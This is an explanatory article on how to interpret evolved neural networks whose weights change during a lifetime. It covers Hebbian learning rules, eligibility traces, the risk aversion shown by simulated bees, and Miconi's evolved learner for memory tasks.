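# How to explain what an evolved network computes when its weights keep changing

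## Networks whose connections change while they run

An artificial neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, and the connections between them. At any moment, each neuron has an activity, which is a number, and each connection has a strength, called its weight. A neuron computes its activity by multiplying the activity of each neuron that feeds into it by the weight of the connection, adding up the results and applying a fixed function to the sum. A network's behavior therefore depends largely on its weights. In most networks, a training procedure adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed.

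In a plastic network, the weights keep changing while the network runs, in response to its own activity and often to reward. The term comes from neuroscience, where synaptic plasticity means the strengthening and weakening of connections between brain cells, which neuroscientists regard as the main basis of long-term learning. Researchers have built plastic networks to control simulated animals and robots, to learn small laboratory tasks and to model text. In sequence models, the changing connections are called fast weights. Many plastic networks were produced by simulated evolution, which makes them harder to explain because nobody wrote down how they should learn.

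A copy of an ordinary trained network's weights is a sound basis for explaining it. Anyone who has the weights, the input and (if the connections form loops) the current activity can compute the output, and whatever an analyst works out about the weights stays true for as long as the network is in use. A plastic network's weights change as it runs, so a copy describes them at only one moment. The copy is enough to compute the next output in the same way, but the output a hundred steps later also depends on the rule that changes the weights and on what the network encounters in the meantime. Two plastic networks that start with identical weights and receive identical inputs can have different weights a minute later because their connections follow different rules.

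A related gap appears in ordinary training, while the weights are still settling. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) saved copies of a small network at many points while it learned a kind of arithmetic. Truong then tripled one training setting for 200 steps and measured the effect on the network's error 500 steps after the saved point. Each copy's response was highly reproducible. Fifteen summary measurements of a copy helped to predict its response relative to other copies from the same training run. But they did not reliably identify copies from different runs that would respond alike. Their apparent advantage was 16.1%, and 30% of placebo versions did as well or better. The study covered only one task and one architecture, and it used summary measurements instead of the full weights. Still, it shows that measurements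 of a network's current state can be insufficient to predict how it will respond to further training, a problem that persists in a plastic network because its weights keep changing.

### Evolution on the outside, plasticity on the inside

Evolution works over many generations to set the numbers that an evolved plastic network starts with, and plasticity then changes the connections while each network runs. *Born to Learn* (Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi, 2017), a survey of the field, makes this combination part of its definition of evolved plastic networks, in which an evolutionary algorithm determines parts of the network and other parts change in response to the signals that pass through it.

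An evolved network is one whose inherited parameters came from mutation and selection, or from an evolution strategy, over many lifetimes. An evolution strategy makes many randomly altered copies of one candidate, scores them all, and shifts the candidate towards the alterations that scored well. A lifetime is one run of a network, during which the inherited parameters stay constant and the plastic weights may change. Some papers use "episode" to mean a lifetime, while others use it to mean a short stretch within one.

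In *Big Brains and Changing Environments*, Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2026) evolved networks that adjusted their weights while foraging on a small grid, where an item's colour showed whether it was food or poison. Evolution ran for 1,100 generations with 150 networks at a time. Each network lived ten separate lives of 100 episodes of 100 steps each, and only the second half of each life counted towards its score. Nothing it learned passed to the next life or to its offspring. In the harder version of the task, the colours changed meaning every season. Inherited weights therefore couldn't encode which colours currently meant food, so evolution could only supply a good way of learning this.

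### The strength of a connection at a given moment

It helps to split each connection into a part that stays constant and a part that changes. Miconi (2021), in *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, writes the strengths of all the connections in an evolved network as

W + Π ⊙ P(t)

One can read this as "W plus Pi times P at time t, entry by entry". Each capital letter stands for a table of numbers with one entry per connection. W holds the fixed weights, which the network has from birth. P(t) holds the plastic weights, which start at zero and change during the network's lifetime, so their values depend on the time t. Π (the Greek capital letter pi, unrelated to the number 3.14) holds the plasticity coefficients, inherited numbers that set how much each plastic weight counts. The circled dot means that each entry of Π multiplies only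 the matching entry of P. The result is the effective weight, the strength of a connection at that moment. Miconi's network has 70 neurons, so each table has 4,900 entries.

A connection with a coefficient of zero stays fixed even if its plastic weight changes, and one with a fixed weight of zero is wholly plastic. Not every design has both parts. In *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, Najarro and Risi (2020) started each life of their evolved controllers with new random weights, which then changed during that life. For these connections, the controllers inherited only the rule for changing the weights. The term plasticity coefficient therefore also covers the inherited constants in such a rule.

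### Rules for changing a connection

The rules in question descend from an idea of the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection grows stronger when the neuron on its sending side repeatedly helps to make the neuron on its receiving side fire. In the broad sense used here, a Hebbian rule is any rule that changes a connection according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. A general version, the ABCD rule, is

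Δw = η (A · pre · post + B · pre + C · post + D)

Here Δw ("delta w") is the change in the weight at one step, "pre" is the activity of the sending neuron, and "post" is that of the receiving neuron. The rate η ("eta") scales every change. A sets how strongly the connection responds when both neurons are active, B how it responds to the sending neuron alone, and C how it responds to the receiving neuron alone. D adds the same amount at every step, whatever the neurons do. *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning* (2020) gives the rule in this form, with all five constants fixed during the episode, and traces it to work by Andrea Soltoggio and colleagues in 2007.

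With A = 1 and the other constants at zero, the rule is plain Hebbian learning, and positive activities can only increase the weight. If B is changed to −0.5, the bracket becomes pre × (post − 0.5), so the connection strengthens when the receiving neuron is more than half active and weakens when it is less than half active. Evolution can set these constants once for the whole network or separately for every connection. Najarro and Risi set them separately, so their four-legged robot, which has 12,288 connections, inherits 61,440 constants, too many for anyone to read as an explanation.

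None of this accounts for how well the network performed, so many designs add neuromodulation, a signal such as reward that scales, gates or reverses the weight changes. The name refers to brain chemicals such as dopamine. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) distinguishes two-factor rules, which multiply the activities of the two connected neurons, from three-factor rules, which also multiply by the reward.

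Reward usually arrives late, however, when the activity that earned it has already died away. The usual remedy is an eligibility trace, a fading record at each connection of how active its two neurons have recently been together. Reward then acts on the record:

E ← λE + pre · post

P ← P + η · R · E

The arrow means "becomes". E is the trace, λ ("lambda") is the fraction of it that survives each step, and R is the reward signal. Heesom-Green and colleagues apply a rule of this form directly to the weight. Their R is the reward minus its recent average, so an outcome has to be better than usual to strengthen anything. In *Backpropamine* (Miconi, Rawal and colleagues, 2020), the network computes the modulatory signal itself, and the signal can be positive or negative. In Miconi's evolved network, the trace multiplies the sending neuron's activity by small random disturbances of the receiving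 neuron instead of by that neuron's full activity, so a disturbance followed by reward becomes more likely to recur.

### One connection by hand

For example, a connection with a fixed weight of 0.2 and a plasticity coefficient of 0.5 starts a lifetime with a plastic weight of zero, so its effective weight is 0.2. The sending neuron has an activity of 1.0 and the receiving neuron 0.8. Their product, 0.8, goes into the trace, and a reward of +1 arrives immediately. With a rate of 0.1, the plastic weight rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The effective weight becomes 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.24.

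With a reward of −1, the same step lowers the plastic weight to −0.08 and the effective weight to 0.16. A reward of zero leaves both weights unchanged. If the reward of +1 comes five steps late, with both neurons silent in between and the trace losing a tenth of its value at each step, the trace has fallen to 0.47 by the time the reward arrives, and the effective weight reaches only about 0.224.

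The same arithmetic shows what a snapshot leaves out. Suppose that someone measures an effective weight of 0.24 and nothing else. It could belong to the connection just described. It could also belong to a connection with a fixed weight of 0.24 and a coefficient of zero, or to one with a fixed weight of 0.2, a coefficient of 0.1 and a plastic weight of 0.4. One more rewarded step of the same size takes these connections to 0.28, 0.24 and 0.248. They were indistinguishable before it. (Even a complete record of the effective weights does not fix the coefficient, since doubling it and halving the rate gives the same record.)

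When the rule is simple enough, reading it can explain a good deal. *Evolving Plasticity for Autonomous Learning under Changing Environmental Conditions* (Yaman, Iacca and colleagues, 2019) uses deliberately simple rules. Each neuron is either on or off, and a single rule covers the whole network. For each of the four on/off combinations of two connected neurons, after either reward or punishment, the rule specifies whether to strengthen the connection, weaken it or leave it unchanged. These eight situations allow 6,561 possible rules. On a foraging task whose good and bad items swapped roles every 5,000 steps, 164 of the 300 best evolved rules specified the same changes. They changed nothing after reward, but after punishment they weakened a connection if both its neurons had been on and strengthened it if only the sending neuron had.

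A hand-written rule of the kind a textbook would suggest, which strengthened active connections after reward and weakened them after punishment, scored 0.2 on the task, against about 50 for the best evolved rule. Yaman and colleagues think that continued change after reward may damage weights that are already good. This is plausible, but they infer it from the scores, and you can't tell why even a one-line rule works just by reading it.

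### From evolved rules to trained ones

Researchers began to evolve learning rules around 1990. Soltoggio and colleagues recount that David Chalmers evolved a rule with a teaching signal in 1990, and that in a fifth of the runs evolution produced the delta rule, a standard method engineers had worked out decades earlier. In 1993 Stefano Nolfi and Domenico Parisi evolved networks that produced their own teaching signals. By 2000 Dario Floreano and Joseba Urzelai were evolving Hebbian rules for robot controllers of 12 neurons that started from random weights. For some time it remained unclear whether plasticity was worth including. A 2003 comparison on a foraging task found that networks with fixed weights and looping connections did about as well as plastic ones, since they could store what they had learned in their circulating activity. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with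 Online Plasticity* points out that the plastic networks in that comparison had two-factor rules, which don't include reward. In 2008 Soltoggio and others let mutation add or remove modulatory neurons in networks that had to find a moving reward in a maze. The best networks had such neurons, and kept them in a later phase when mutation could delete them but not add them.

The other line of work replaces evolution with gradient descent as the outer process. *Differentiable plasticity* (Miconi, Clune and Stanley, 2018) uses this standard training method to set the fixed weights and plasticity coefficients. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each of these numbers would affect the error, then adjusts them all accordingly. A network with more than two million such numbers learned to memorise photographs that were not in its training data and to restore them when half was missing.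 *Backpropamine* then added neuromodulation. Within a lifetime, the connections in these networks change by the same kind of equations as those in evolved networks, so the same methods of analysis apply. Evolution is still used alongside gradient descent, and *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) applies plasticity to networks that grow their own wiring.

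### What there is to record

A researcher can record every quantity exactly in a simulated network, unlike in a brain. The table lists what evolution or training provides separately from what happens during the network's lifetime.

| Quantity | During a lifetime |
|---|---|
| Fixed weights (W) | Constant |
| Plasticity coefficients (Π, or A, B, C and D) and rate (η) | Constant |
| Activity of each neuron | Changes at every step |
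| Eligibility traces (E) | Change at every step |
| Plastic weights (P) | Start at zero, or at random where there is no fixed part, and change by the rule |
| Modulatory signal (R) | Comes from the environment or from the network itself |

Recording every quantity that changes can quickly produce a lot of data. One lifetime of Miconi's network lasts 20,000 steps and produces 1.4 million activity values. Its plastic weights change only when a reward signal arrives, once in each of 400 trials, but they still add nearly two million values. The modulatory signal is worth recording separately, even where reward drives it. In *Backpropamine*, Miconi and colleagues plotted a trained network's signal and found that it reacted to reward in a complex way that varied over time.

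The weight trajectory is the path that the weights follow over a lifetime. It may wander or lead to an attractor, a state or repeating cycle to which a system returns after a disturbance. An attractor that is a single state is called a fixed point, and one that is a repeating cycle is called a limit cycle. Najarro and Risi expected their rules to create an attractor that would draw random starting weights towards values that work well.

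Unlike recording, an intervention deliberately changes the network's activity, weights or plasticity rule to see how its behaviour responds. Freezing, an intervention that exists only for plastic networks, stops the weight changes partway through a lifetime while the network keeps running. If the behaviour persists, the network needed the weights it had reached but no further change. If the behaviour collapses, the network relied on its weights continuing to change.

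### Three questions to keep apart

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers who study the insides of neural networks often mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another. They set out five principles, partly drawn from the history of neuroscience. For networks whose weights keep changing, the most useful distinctions separate three questions: what information is present, what the behaviour depends on, and what algorithm the network is carrying out.

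Decoding tests what information is present in a network. A researcher tries to predict a task variable, such as which stimulus came first, from recorded activity or weights. If the prediction succeeds, the information is there, but it may have no effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that a network can carry information left over from earlier processing that nothing downstream uses. For example, if the connection worked out above has a plasticity coefficient of zero, its plastic weight still moves to 0.08 after reward and to −0.08 after punishment, so anyone who records it can tell perfectly which one occurred. But the effective weight stays at 0.2, so the behaviour is the same either way.

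Finding out what a network's behaviour depends on requires intervening on its activity. The results can disagree with decoding in both directions, as *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found in image-processing networks that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activity belonging to the objects with activity from another image flipped the network's answer, although decoding recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, the count could be decoded very well from the objects' activity, but the same replacement no longer affected the answer.

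Interventions also have a weakness, because the rest of the system reacts to them. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing one brain region immediately disrupted singing, while permanently damaging it caused only a temporary deficit. This problem should be worse in a plastic network, because the remaining connections keep changing after the intervention and may compensate for the loss or add to it.

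To establish what a part computes, and not only that it matters, Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation it is supposed to perform and working out in advance which quantities an intervention should change, when, and which it should leave alone. Their example is a mouse that has to hold a planned movement in mind. When experimenters silenced the relevant region on one side of the brain, activity there soon returned to its usual course. When they silenced both sides, activity did not recover before the mouse had to respond. It took both results to show that each side can hold the plan and restore it in the other.

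An explanation of a plastic network's algorithm has to cover how the network learns as well as how it performs the task. In *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly*, Miconi and Kay (2023) first asked how a gradient-trained plastic network represents and manipulates incoming information in its activity, and then how it learns those representations from one trial to the next.

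## Simulated bees: explaining foraging from an evolved learning rule

If a network is small enough, a researcher can predict its behaviour from its learning rule alone. Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002) did this in *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments* for simulated bumblebees that learn which colour of flower holds more nectar. They evolved the bees' learning rule, examined its coefficients, and showed from the rule why the bees avoid risk.

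The puzzle came from an experiment on live bees that Leslie Real reported in 1991. Blue flowers always held 2 µl of sugar solution, while yellow flowers held 6 µl a third of the time and nothing otherwise. Both colours averaged 2 µl, yet about 85% of the bees' visits were to blue. The usual explanation is a utility function in which each extra drop is worth less to the bee than the one before, so a certain 2 µl is worth more than a one-in-three chance of 6 µl. In 1995 Read Montague and colleagues published a model with such a function and a hand-written learning rule. Niv and colleagues later left out the utility function and let evolution set the learning rule.

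### The bee and its genome

A simulated bee lives for 100 trials. It starts each trial eight to nine units above a field of 60 × 60 blue and yellow squares, which it sees through a single eye with a narrow field of view. At each step, it descends one unit and either keeps its heading or turns in a random new direction. The trial ends when it lands and drinks whatever the flower holds.

A single neuron, P, controls the bee. Its inputs are the shares of the view that are blue, yellow and neutral (the ground outside the field), the change in each share since the previous step, and the amount of nectar, which is zero during flight. P is the weighted sum of these inputs, and the weight for nectar is always 1. The probability of turning is

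p(turn) = 1 / (1 + exp(m · P + b))

where m and b are inherited. With m = 25 and b = 0.1, for instance, a bee turns 7% of the time when P is 0.1 and 92% of the time when P is −0.1. If the weight for changes in blue is large, a growing patch of blue raises P and keeps the bee on course, so it tends to land on blue.

The genome has 28 genes. Fifteen describe the bee at birth: which of its seven possible connections exist, six starting weights, and m and b. The other thirteen govern learning. One is the learning rate η, and eight are two sets of the four constants in the ABCD rule, one set for the colour shares and one for the changes in them. The last four are switches that can make learning in one group of connections depend on activity in another.

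Each generation had 100 bees, and those that gathered more nectar were more likely to become parents. In each generation, every flower of one randomly chosen colour held 0.7 µl of nectar. A fifth of the flowers of the other colour held 1 µl, and the rest held none. The colours swapped roles at a random point in the middle half of each bee's life, so an inborn preference for one colour helped little.

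### The rule that evolved

Five of the ten evolutionary runs produced bees that learned. In every run, nectar intake first jumped when the bees acquired a negative weight for neutral ground, which kept them from landing outside the field. In the five successful runs, it jumped again when the bees acquired eight crucial genes almost simultaneously. All five runs evolved the same four connections: the neutral share, the change in blue, the change in yellow, and nectar. They also evolved a switch that tied learning in the two colour-change connections to the nectar input, so that these connections changed only when the bee landed. Bees that lacked even one or two of the crucial genes failed to learn.

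Because learning happens only on landing, the ABCD rule becomes much simpler. Just before landing, the chosen colour usually fills the bee's view, and the model assumes no visual input while the bee drinks. The change in that colour is therefore 0 − 1 = −1, and all other visual inputs are zero. If R is the nectar received and W is the weight for the chosen colour, then P = R − W. This is a prediction error, the difference between the nectar the bee got and the amount stored in the weight. Putting these values into the ABCD rule gives the change in W and the change in W′, the weight for the other colour:

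ΔW = η [(C − A)(R − W) + (D − B)]

ΔW′ = η [C (R − W) + D]

The table gives the average coefficients in the last generation of each successful run. The last two columns follow from the others.

| Run | A | B | C | D | C − A | D − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −1.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −1.7 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 1.4 | −0.3 |
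| 4 | −1.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| 5 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 1.3 | −0.5 |

A is strongly negative in every run, while B, C and D are smaller and B and C vary in sign. A negative A would normally make a rule anti-Hebbian, weakening a connection when both its neurons are active. Here the input at landing is also negative, so C − A is positive and the weight moves towards the amount of nectar just received. With A = −1 and the other constants at zero, the rule is ΔW = η(R − W), the same error correction as in the delta rule, which evolved in Chalmers's runs. When Niv and colleagues recorded the two colour weights over 20 trials, each roughly followed the expected nectar from its colour.

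The smaller coefficients explain why some bees explore more than others. When a landing brings no surprise, the weight for the other colour changes by ηD. In one bee D was 0.25, so the colour it was ignoring became more attractive with each landing until the bee tried it again. In another, D was −0.04, and that bee mostly stayed with the better flower.

### Deriving risk aversion

Niv and colleagues took 200 bees from the successful runs and tested them on flowers that the bees had not evolved with. Every flower of one colour held 0.5 µl, while half the flowers of the other colour held 1 µl and the rest were empty. Both colours held the same amount on average, but the bees preferred the constant one. The constant flower had also been the richer one during evolution, so the bees might have inherited this preference. To test this, the researchers evolved new populations with two constant flowers,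 holding 0.8 and 0.3 µl. These bees had not met a variable flower before the test, but they avoided it too.

The derivation uses the simple form of the rule, ΔW = η(R − W). The weight for the constant flower settles at 0.5. The weight for the variable flower becomes an average of past rewards in which recent ones count most:

W = η [v₁ + (1 − η) v₂ + (1 − η)² v₃ + …]

Here v₁ is the nectar from the latest visit to that colour, v₂ the nectar from the visit before, and so on. The weight is correct on average, but it is usually too high or too low, and it stays too low for longer than it stays too high. When the weight is too high, the bee soon returns and finds an empty flower, which corrects the weight. When it is too low, the bee stays away from that colour, so it gets no nectar there to correct the weight.

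Suppose, for example, that the bee chooses the variable flower with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−4(W − 0.5))), so that equal weights give even odds. W starts at 0.5, and four visits to the flower yield 1, 0, 0 and 1 µl. On average, the bee makes 1/p choices up to and including its next visit to that flower.

| Nectar | W at η = 0.8 | Choices to next visit | W at η = 0.1 | Choices to next visit |
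|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.2 | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0.18 | 4.6 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 0.04 | 7.4 | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.3 | 0.50 | 2.0 |

At the high learning rate, a bee visits the variable flower four times in about 14.5 choices, or 28%, although the flower's nectar averaged exactly 0.5 µl. At the low rate, it visits four times in about 8 choices, or half. Over many visits, the shares are 27% at the high rate and 47% at the low rate. The evolved bees had learning rates of around 0.8.

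The proof generalises this arithmetic. The long-run share of visits to the variable flower is 1 divided by the average of 1/p. If 1/p is a convex function of W (its graph curves upwards), its average over a spread of weights is larger than its value at the average weight. At that point both weights are 0.5 and the bee is indifferent, so p is one half and 1/p is 2. The share is therefore below one half at any learning rate above zero. A higher rate spreads the weights more widely and lowers the share further. Convexity is a mild condition, and the choice rule in the example meets it.

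This proof does not cover the evolved bees' rules, which also change the weight of the colour the bee did not visit. With D = 0.25 and η = 0.8, that weight rises by 0.2 at each unsurprising landing, so a low estimate doesn't last long. The evidence that the bees are still risk-averse in this case comes from the simulations, which used the full evolved rules.

### Probability matching

When two food sources give the same amount with different probabilities, some animals divide their visits in proportion to those probabilities. This behaviour, called probability matching, yields less food than always choosing the better source. Biologists had explained it by competition, because a forager that follows the crowd to the best source has to share it. The simulated bees also came close to matching, although they evolved and foraged alone. When each flower held either 1 µl or nothing, with probabilities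 of 0.8 and 0.4 for the two colours, the bees chose the colours in a ratio close to 2 to 1. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the ratio was close to 4 to 1. In both cases they chose the better colour slightly less often than exact matching predicts.

Niv and colleagues explain this in words but do not prove it. At a high learning rate, each weight jumps between roughly 0 and 1. When both weights are near 0, the bee chooses at random, and the better flower is more likely to give a reward and become the favourite. When both are near 1, the worse flower is more likely to be the first to give no reward.

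This is easier to check in an extreme case, where the learning rate is 1 and the bee always takes the colour with the higher weight, choosing at random between equals. The bee then stays with a colour until it finds an empty flower, which takes an average of five visits for the 0.8 flower, 1.67 for the 0.4 flower and 1.25 for the 0.2 flower. With 0.8 and 0.4 flowers, the ratio of visits is 3 to 1, whereas matching would give 2 to 1. With 0.8 and 0.2 flowers, it is 4 to 1, which equals the matching ratio. The mechanism therefore produces approximate matching, and how close it comes depends on the probabilities and on how randomly the bee chooses.

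### Predictions and tests

The derivation predicts what happens at other learning rates and with other flowers, which a recording of the weights would not have shown. A recording would have shown that the weights follow the nectar and that the variable flower's weight swings widely. Niv and colleagues tested the prediction about learning rates by intervening on the plasticity rule itself, holding the learning rate of 40 evolved bees at a series of values. Higher rates led to more visits to the constant flower, as the proof requires. They also put an evolved controller and its learning rule into a small wheeled robot that foraged along walls lined with coloured flowers. The robot learned quickly and avoided the variable flowers.

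They also proposed measuring how fast individual real bees learn and checking whether the faster learners avoid risk more, but they did not carry out this test.

The same reasoning works when the variable option is better on average. In *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022) study learners that use the same simple rule to choose between a certain reward of 1 and a variable one that averages 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1. They use Jerker Denrell's result that such learners come to prefer the certain reward when η(β + 1) exceeds 2, where β measures how strongly choices follow the weights. Niv and colleagues' formula for the share of visits gives the same threshold. With β = 4, as in the example above, any learning rate η over 0.4 makes the learner avoid an option whose average reward is 50% higher.

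If risk aversion comes from missing evidence, supplying the evidence should reduce it. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (Denrell, 2007) derives this effect for learners who also see what the option they passed up would have yielded. Denrell also found that risk seeking can emerge when the variable option has a negatively skewed distribution, with occasional results far below its average. Niv and colleagues' proof has no such exception, but it concerns long-run visits at a constant learning rate.

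Evolution does not have to produce risk-averse learners. Homma and Takezawa (2024), in *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, evolved separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. In most tasks where the riskier option had the higher average reward, the rate for bad surprises fell below 0.25, and the learners came to choose that option. Their tasks stayed the same throughout, whereas the bees' flowers swapped roles partway through life. The bees' risk aversion is thus a side effect of a high learning rate that helped them adjust to the swap.

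It is less certain whether real animals work this way. *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems* (Biele, Erev and Ert, 2009) found that people typically did not become risk-averse when choosing between options whose payoffs kept changing. According to *Aversive view memories and risk perception in navigating ants*, experiments on honeybees and bumblebees have variously found risk avoidance, risk seeking and no preference. These results are evidence against the model as an account of animals, but not against the explanation of the simulated network.

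### Why the derivation was possible

The derivation was possible because there was so little to track. Only two weights matter for the choice between colours, and they stay constant during flight. Each weight is a single number that summarises everything the bee has learned about one colour. The equations remain simple because reward arrives at the moment of landing, so the network needs no eligibility trace, and because P is a plain sum. The proof still covers only a constant flower against a variable one, and Niv and colleagues had to use simulation for two variable flowers. When they tried to evolve bees in a field where both colours were variable, no learning appeared after thousands of generations.

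Later networks overcame that failure. In *Evolving Neuromodulatory Topologies for Reinforcement Learning-like Problems*, Soltoggio, Dürr and colleagues (2007) let evolution design the wiring, including neurons that modulate learning, and obtained bees that could also cope with two variable flowers. In *Neural Plasticity and Minimal Topologies for Reward-based Learning*, Soltoggio (2008) removed neuromodulation. A single neuron with about five connections, using the A, B and C terms of the rule, solved all four versions of the task. The nectar switch that every successful bee had evolved in 2002 was therefore necessary only in that design, which lacked the separate landing signal that Soltoggio's bees received. Soltoggio did not work out how the smaller networks learn, and wrote that this needed more analysis.

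Niv and colleagues describe their rules as near-optimal, but they acknowledge in their 2001 conference paper on the same bees that they had no proof of this. In *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms* (2023), evolution produced the same basic rule, driven by reward minus prediction, in every environment setting when the task was to predict rewards. A significantly different rule evolved when the network had to make a decision. An analyst therefore has to derive the behaviour again for each task, and this approach helps little with larger networks whose coefficients show no visible pattern.

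## A memory-task learner: decoding activity when the weights show no pattern

Miconi's evolved network for learning memory tasks has about 5,000 connections, too many for the kind of derivation used to explain the bees. After finding no pattern in the network's parameters, Miconi recorded its activity and tested what information that activity contained.

Miconi posted the work in 2021 and published the final version in 2023. The network evolved on 14 simple tasks. It then had 400 trials to learn, using only stimuli and rewards, to decide whether two stimuli shown one after the other are the same. None of its ancestors had encountered this task.

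### Sixteen tasks and three loops

Each stimulus and each correct response is either 0 or 1. Two stimuli can form four pairs, and a task specifies the correct response to each pair, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible tasks. They include always answering 1, reporting the first stimulus, and answering 1 only if both stimuli were 1. Miconi used 14 of the tasks during evolution and withheld the same-or-different task, which neuroscientists call delayed match-to-sample, and the same task with every correct response reversed.

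Of the 16 tasks, only the two withheld ones can't be solved with a weighted sum and a threshold. Suppose a neuron multiplies the first stimulus by a and the second by b, and responds when the total passes a threshold. The totals are 0 and a + b for the two matching pairs, and a and b for the other two. Both sets add up to a + b, so no threshold can separate the matching pairs from the others. The network therefore has to combine the stimuli in a way that no task in its evolution required.

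Miconi also shows that the task is equivalent to a simplified version of an experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow, in which a monkey must find out which of two objects hides food. The first stimulus stands for the object the experimenter lifts, and the second for whether there is food under it. The monkey should choose object 1 next if the two stimuli match, and object 0 if they don't.

Learning takes place in three nested loops:

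| Loop | Consists of | What it has to learn | Where the result is stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 50 steps | The two stimuli just shown | Activity |
| Lifetime | 400 trials of one task | Which response goes with which pair | Plastic weights |
| Evolution | Up to 1,650 generations | How to learn a task | Fixed weights and plasticity coefficients |

A trial lasts one simulated second. The network receives the two stimuli in turn and, after a short delay, responds through two output neurons, one for each answer. The neuron that is more active over the response period determines the answer. Another neuron then receives a signal indicating whether the answer was right, and the plastic weights change once.

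In each generation, the evolution strategy tested 1,000 altered copies of the current candidate. Each copy lived two lifetimes with different tasks, and nothing it learned in one carried over to the other. Its score was its average error over the last 100 trials of each lifetime, so earlier errors did not count.

Before evolution, the networks learned little during a lifetime. After 1,650 generations, they could learn the same-or-different task. When Miconi instead withheld NAND, the task of answering 0 only if both stimuli were 1, the networks needed only 300 generations and did better on it than on the tasks they had evolved with.

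The network has 70 neurons according to the paper's methods section and 75 according to an appendix, so it has either 4,900 or 5,625 connections. This difference does not affect the conclusions.

### Learning from random disturbances

Miconi chose this network's learning rule, whereas evolution shaped the bees' rule. Here evolution set only the fixed weights and the plasticity coefficients. The chosen rule, node perturbation, is a form of trial and error. At each step, every neuron has a one-in-ten chance of receiving a random disturbance between −0.5 and 0.5. These disturbances replace the receiving neuron's activity in the eligibility trace, which fades by about 2% per step. The rate η is 0.03, and the reward signal R is minus the network's error.

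R is never positive, but connections can still grow stronger. Say a disturbance leaves 0.2 in a connection's trace on one trial, and the error is 0.1. On a second trial, the opposite disturbance leaves −0.2, and the error is 1. The plastic weight changes by 0.03 × (−0.1) × 0.2 = −0.0006 after the first trial and by 0.03 × (−1) × (−0.2) = 0.006 after the second. Overall it rises by 0.0054, which makes the neuron respond more as it did on the first trial, when the error was smaller. If the disturbances had made no difference to the error, the two changes would have cancelled out.

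In *Biologically plausible learning in recurrent neural networks reproduces neural dynamics*, Miconi (2017) explains why the rule uses the disturbance instead of the receiving neuron's full activity. If reward multiplies the full activities of both neurons, it mostly strengthens what they were already doing, which outweighs the small part of the activity that affected the reward.

The rule explains why performance improves over a lifetime. But it is the same for all 16 tasks, so it can't explain how a network that has learned this task works out whether two stimuli match.

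### What the weights looked like

All the plasticity coefficients started at 0.5. By the end of evolution they ranged from 0.0 to 1.83, so some connections had become almost fixed and others more than three times as plastic as before. The largest fixed weights reached 1.77. After a lifetime of learning the withheld task, the plastic weights lay between −0.11 and 0.11. Miconi found no obvious structure in the fixed weights, the coefficients or the plastic weights, and left analysis of the evolved network's structure to future work.

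The learned part of a connection, its coefficient times its plastic weight, can be at most 1.83 × 0.11 ≈ 0.20, about 11% of the largest fixed weight. It reaches this size only if the same connection has both the largest coefficient and the largest plastic weight. In the 2021 version of the paper, the ranges are smaller, with coefficients up to 0.91 and fixed weights up to 0.78, and the same calculation gives 13%.

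Comparison with the largest fixed weight makes learning look too minor, because that weight is an extreme case. The fixed weights started as random numbers with a standard deviation of about 0.18, so roughly three quarters of them were initially smaller than 0.20 in magnitude.

Small weight changes can also add up. Suppose a neuron has 70 inputs, each with an activity of 1 or −1. If its fixed weights are random with a standard deviation of 0.18, their effects partly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.18 × √70 ≈ 1.5. If learning then changes each weight by only 0.02, always in the direction that matches the sending neuron's activity, the effects of these changes don't cancel, and the total shifts by 0.02 × 70 = 1.4. Changes a ninth the size of a typical weight therefore have almost as much effect as all the fixed weights together.

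Experiments Miconi published in 2017 show that such small changes can be enough. Networks of 200 neurons with random, unevolved starting weights learned the mirror image of the same-or-different task, using a variant of node perturbation. The median network took 843 trials to reach 95% correct. No weight could change by more than 0.0001 per trial, so none could have moved by more than about 0.084 in that time, which is less than the starting weights' standard deviation of 0.106.

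Coordinated changes can be hard to see in a table of weights. In *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020) found that low-rank matrices can describe how training changed the weights of recurrent networks, whose connections form loops. In the simplest case, each entry in the table of changes is one number for the receiving neuron times one number for the sending neuron, so in a network of 70 neurons, 140 numbers determine all 4,900 entries. Such a table can still look like noise because the neurons have no natural order. Schuessler and colleagues used gradient descent, so their result does not show that the plastic weights in the evolved network have this structure, but it does mean that seeing no pattern is weak evidence that there is none.

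### Removing plasticity or evolution

A network without plastic weights could in principle learn through its circulating activity, since it receives the signal for right or wrong as an input. To test this, Miconi deleted the plastic part of every connection and ran evolution again, withholding the easier NAND task. The resulting networks learned neither the tasks they had evolved with nor NAND. Doubling the number of neurons to 150 did not help, although it gave the network twice as many evolved parameters as the plastic version.

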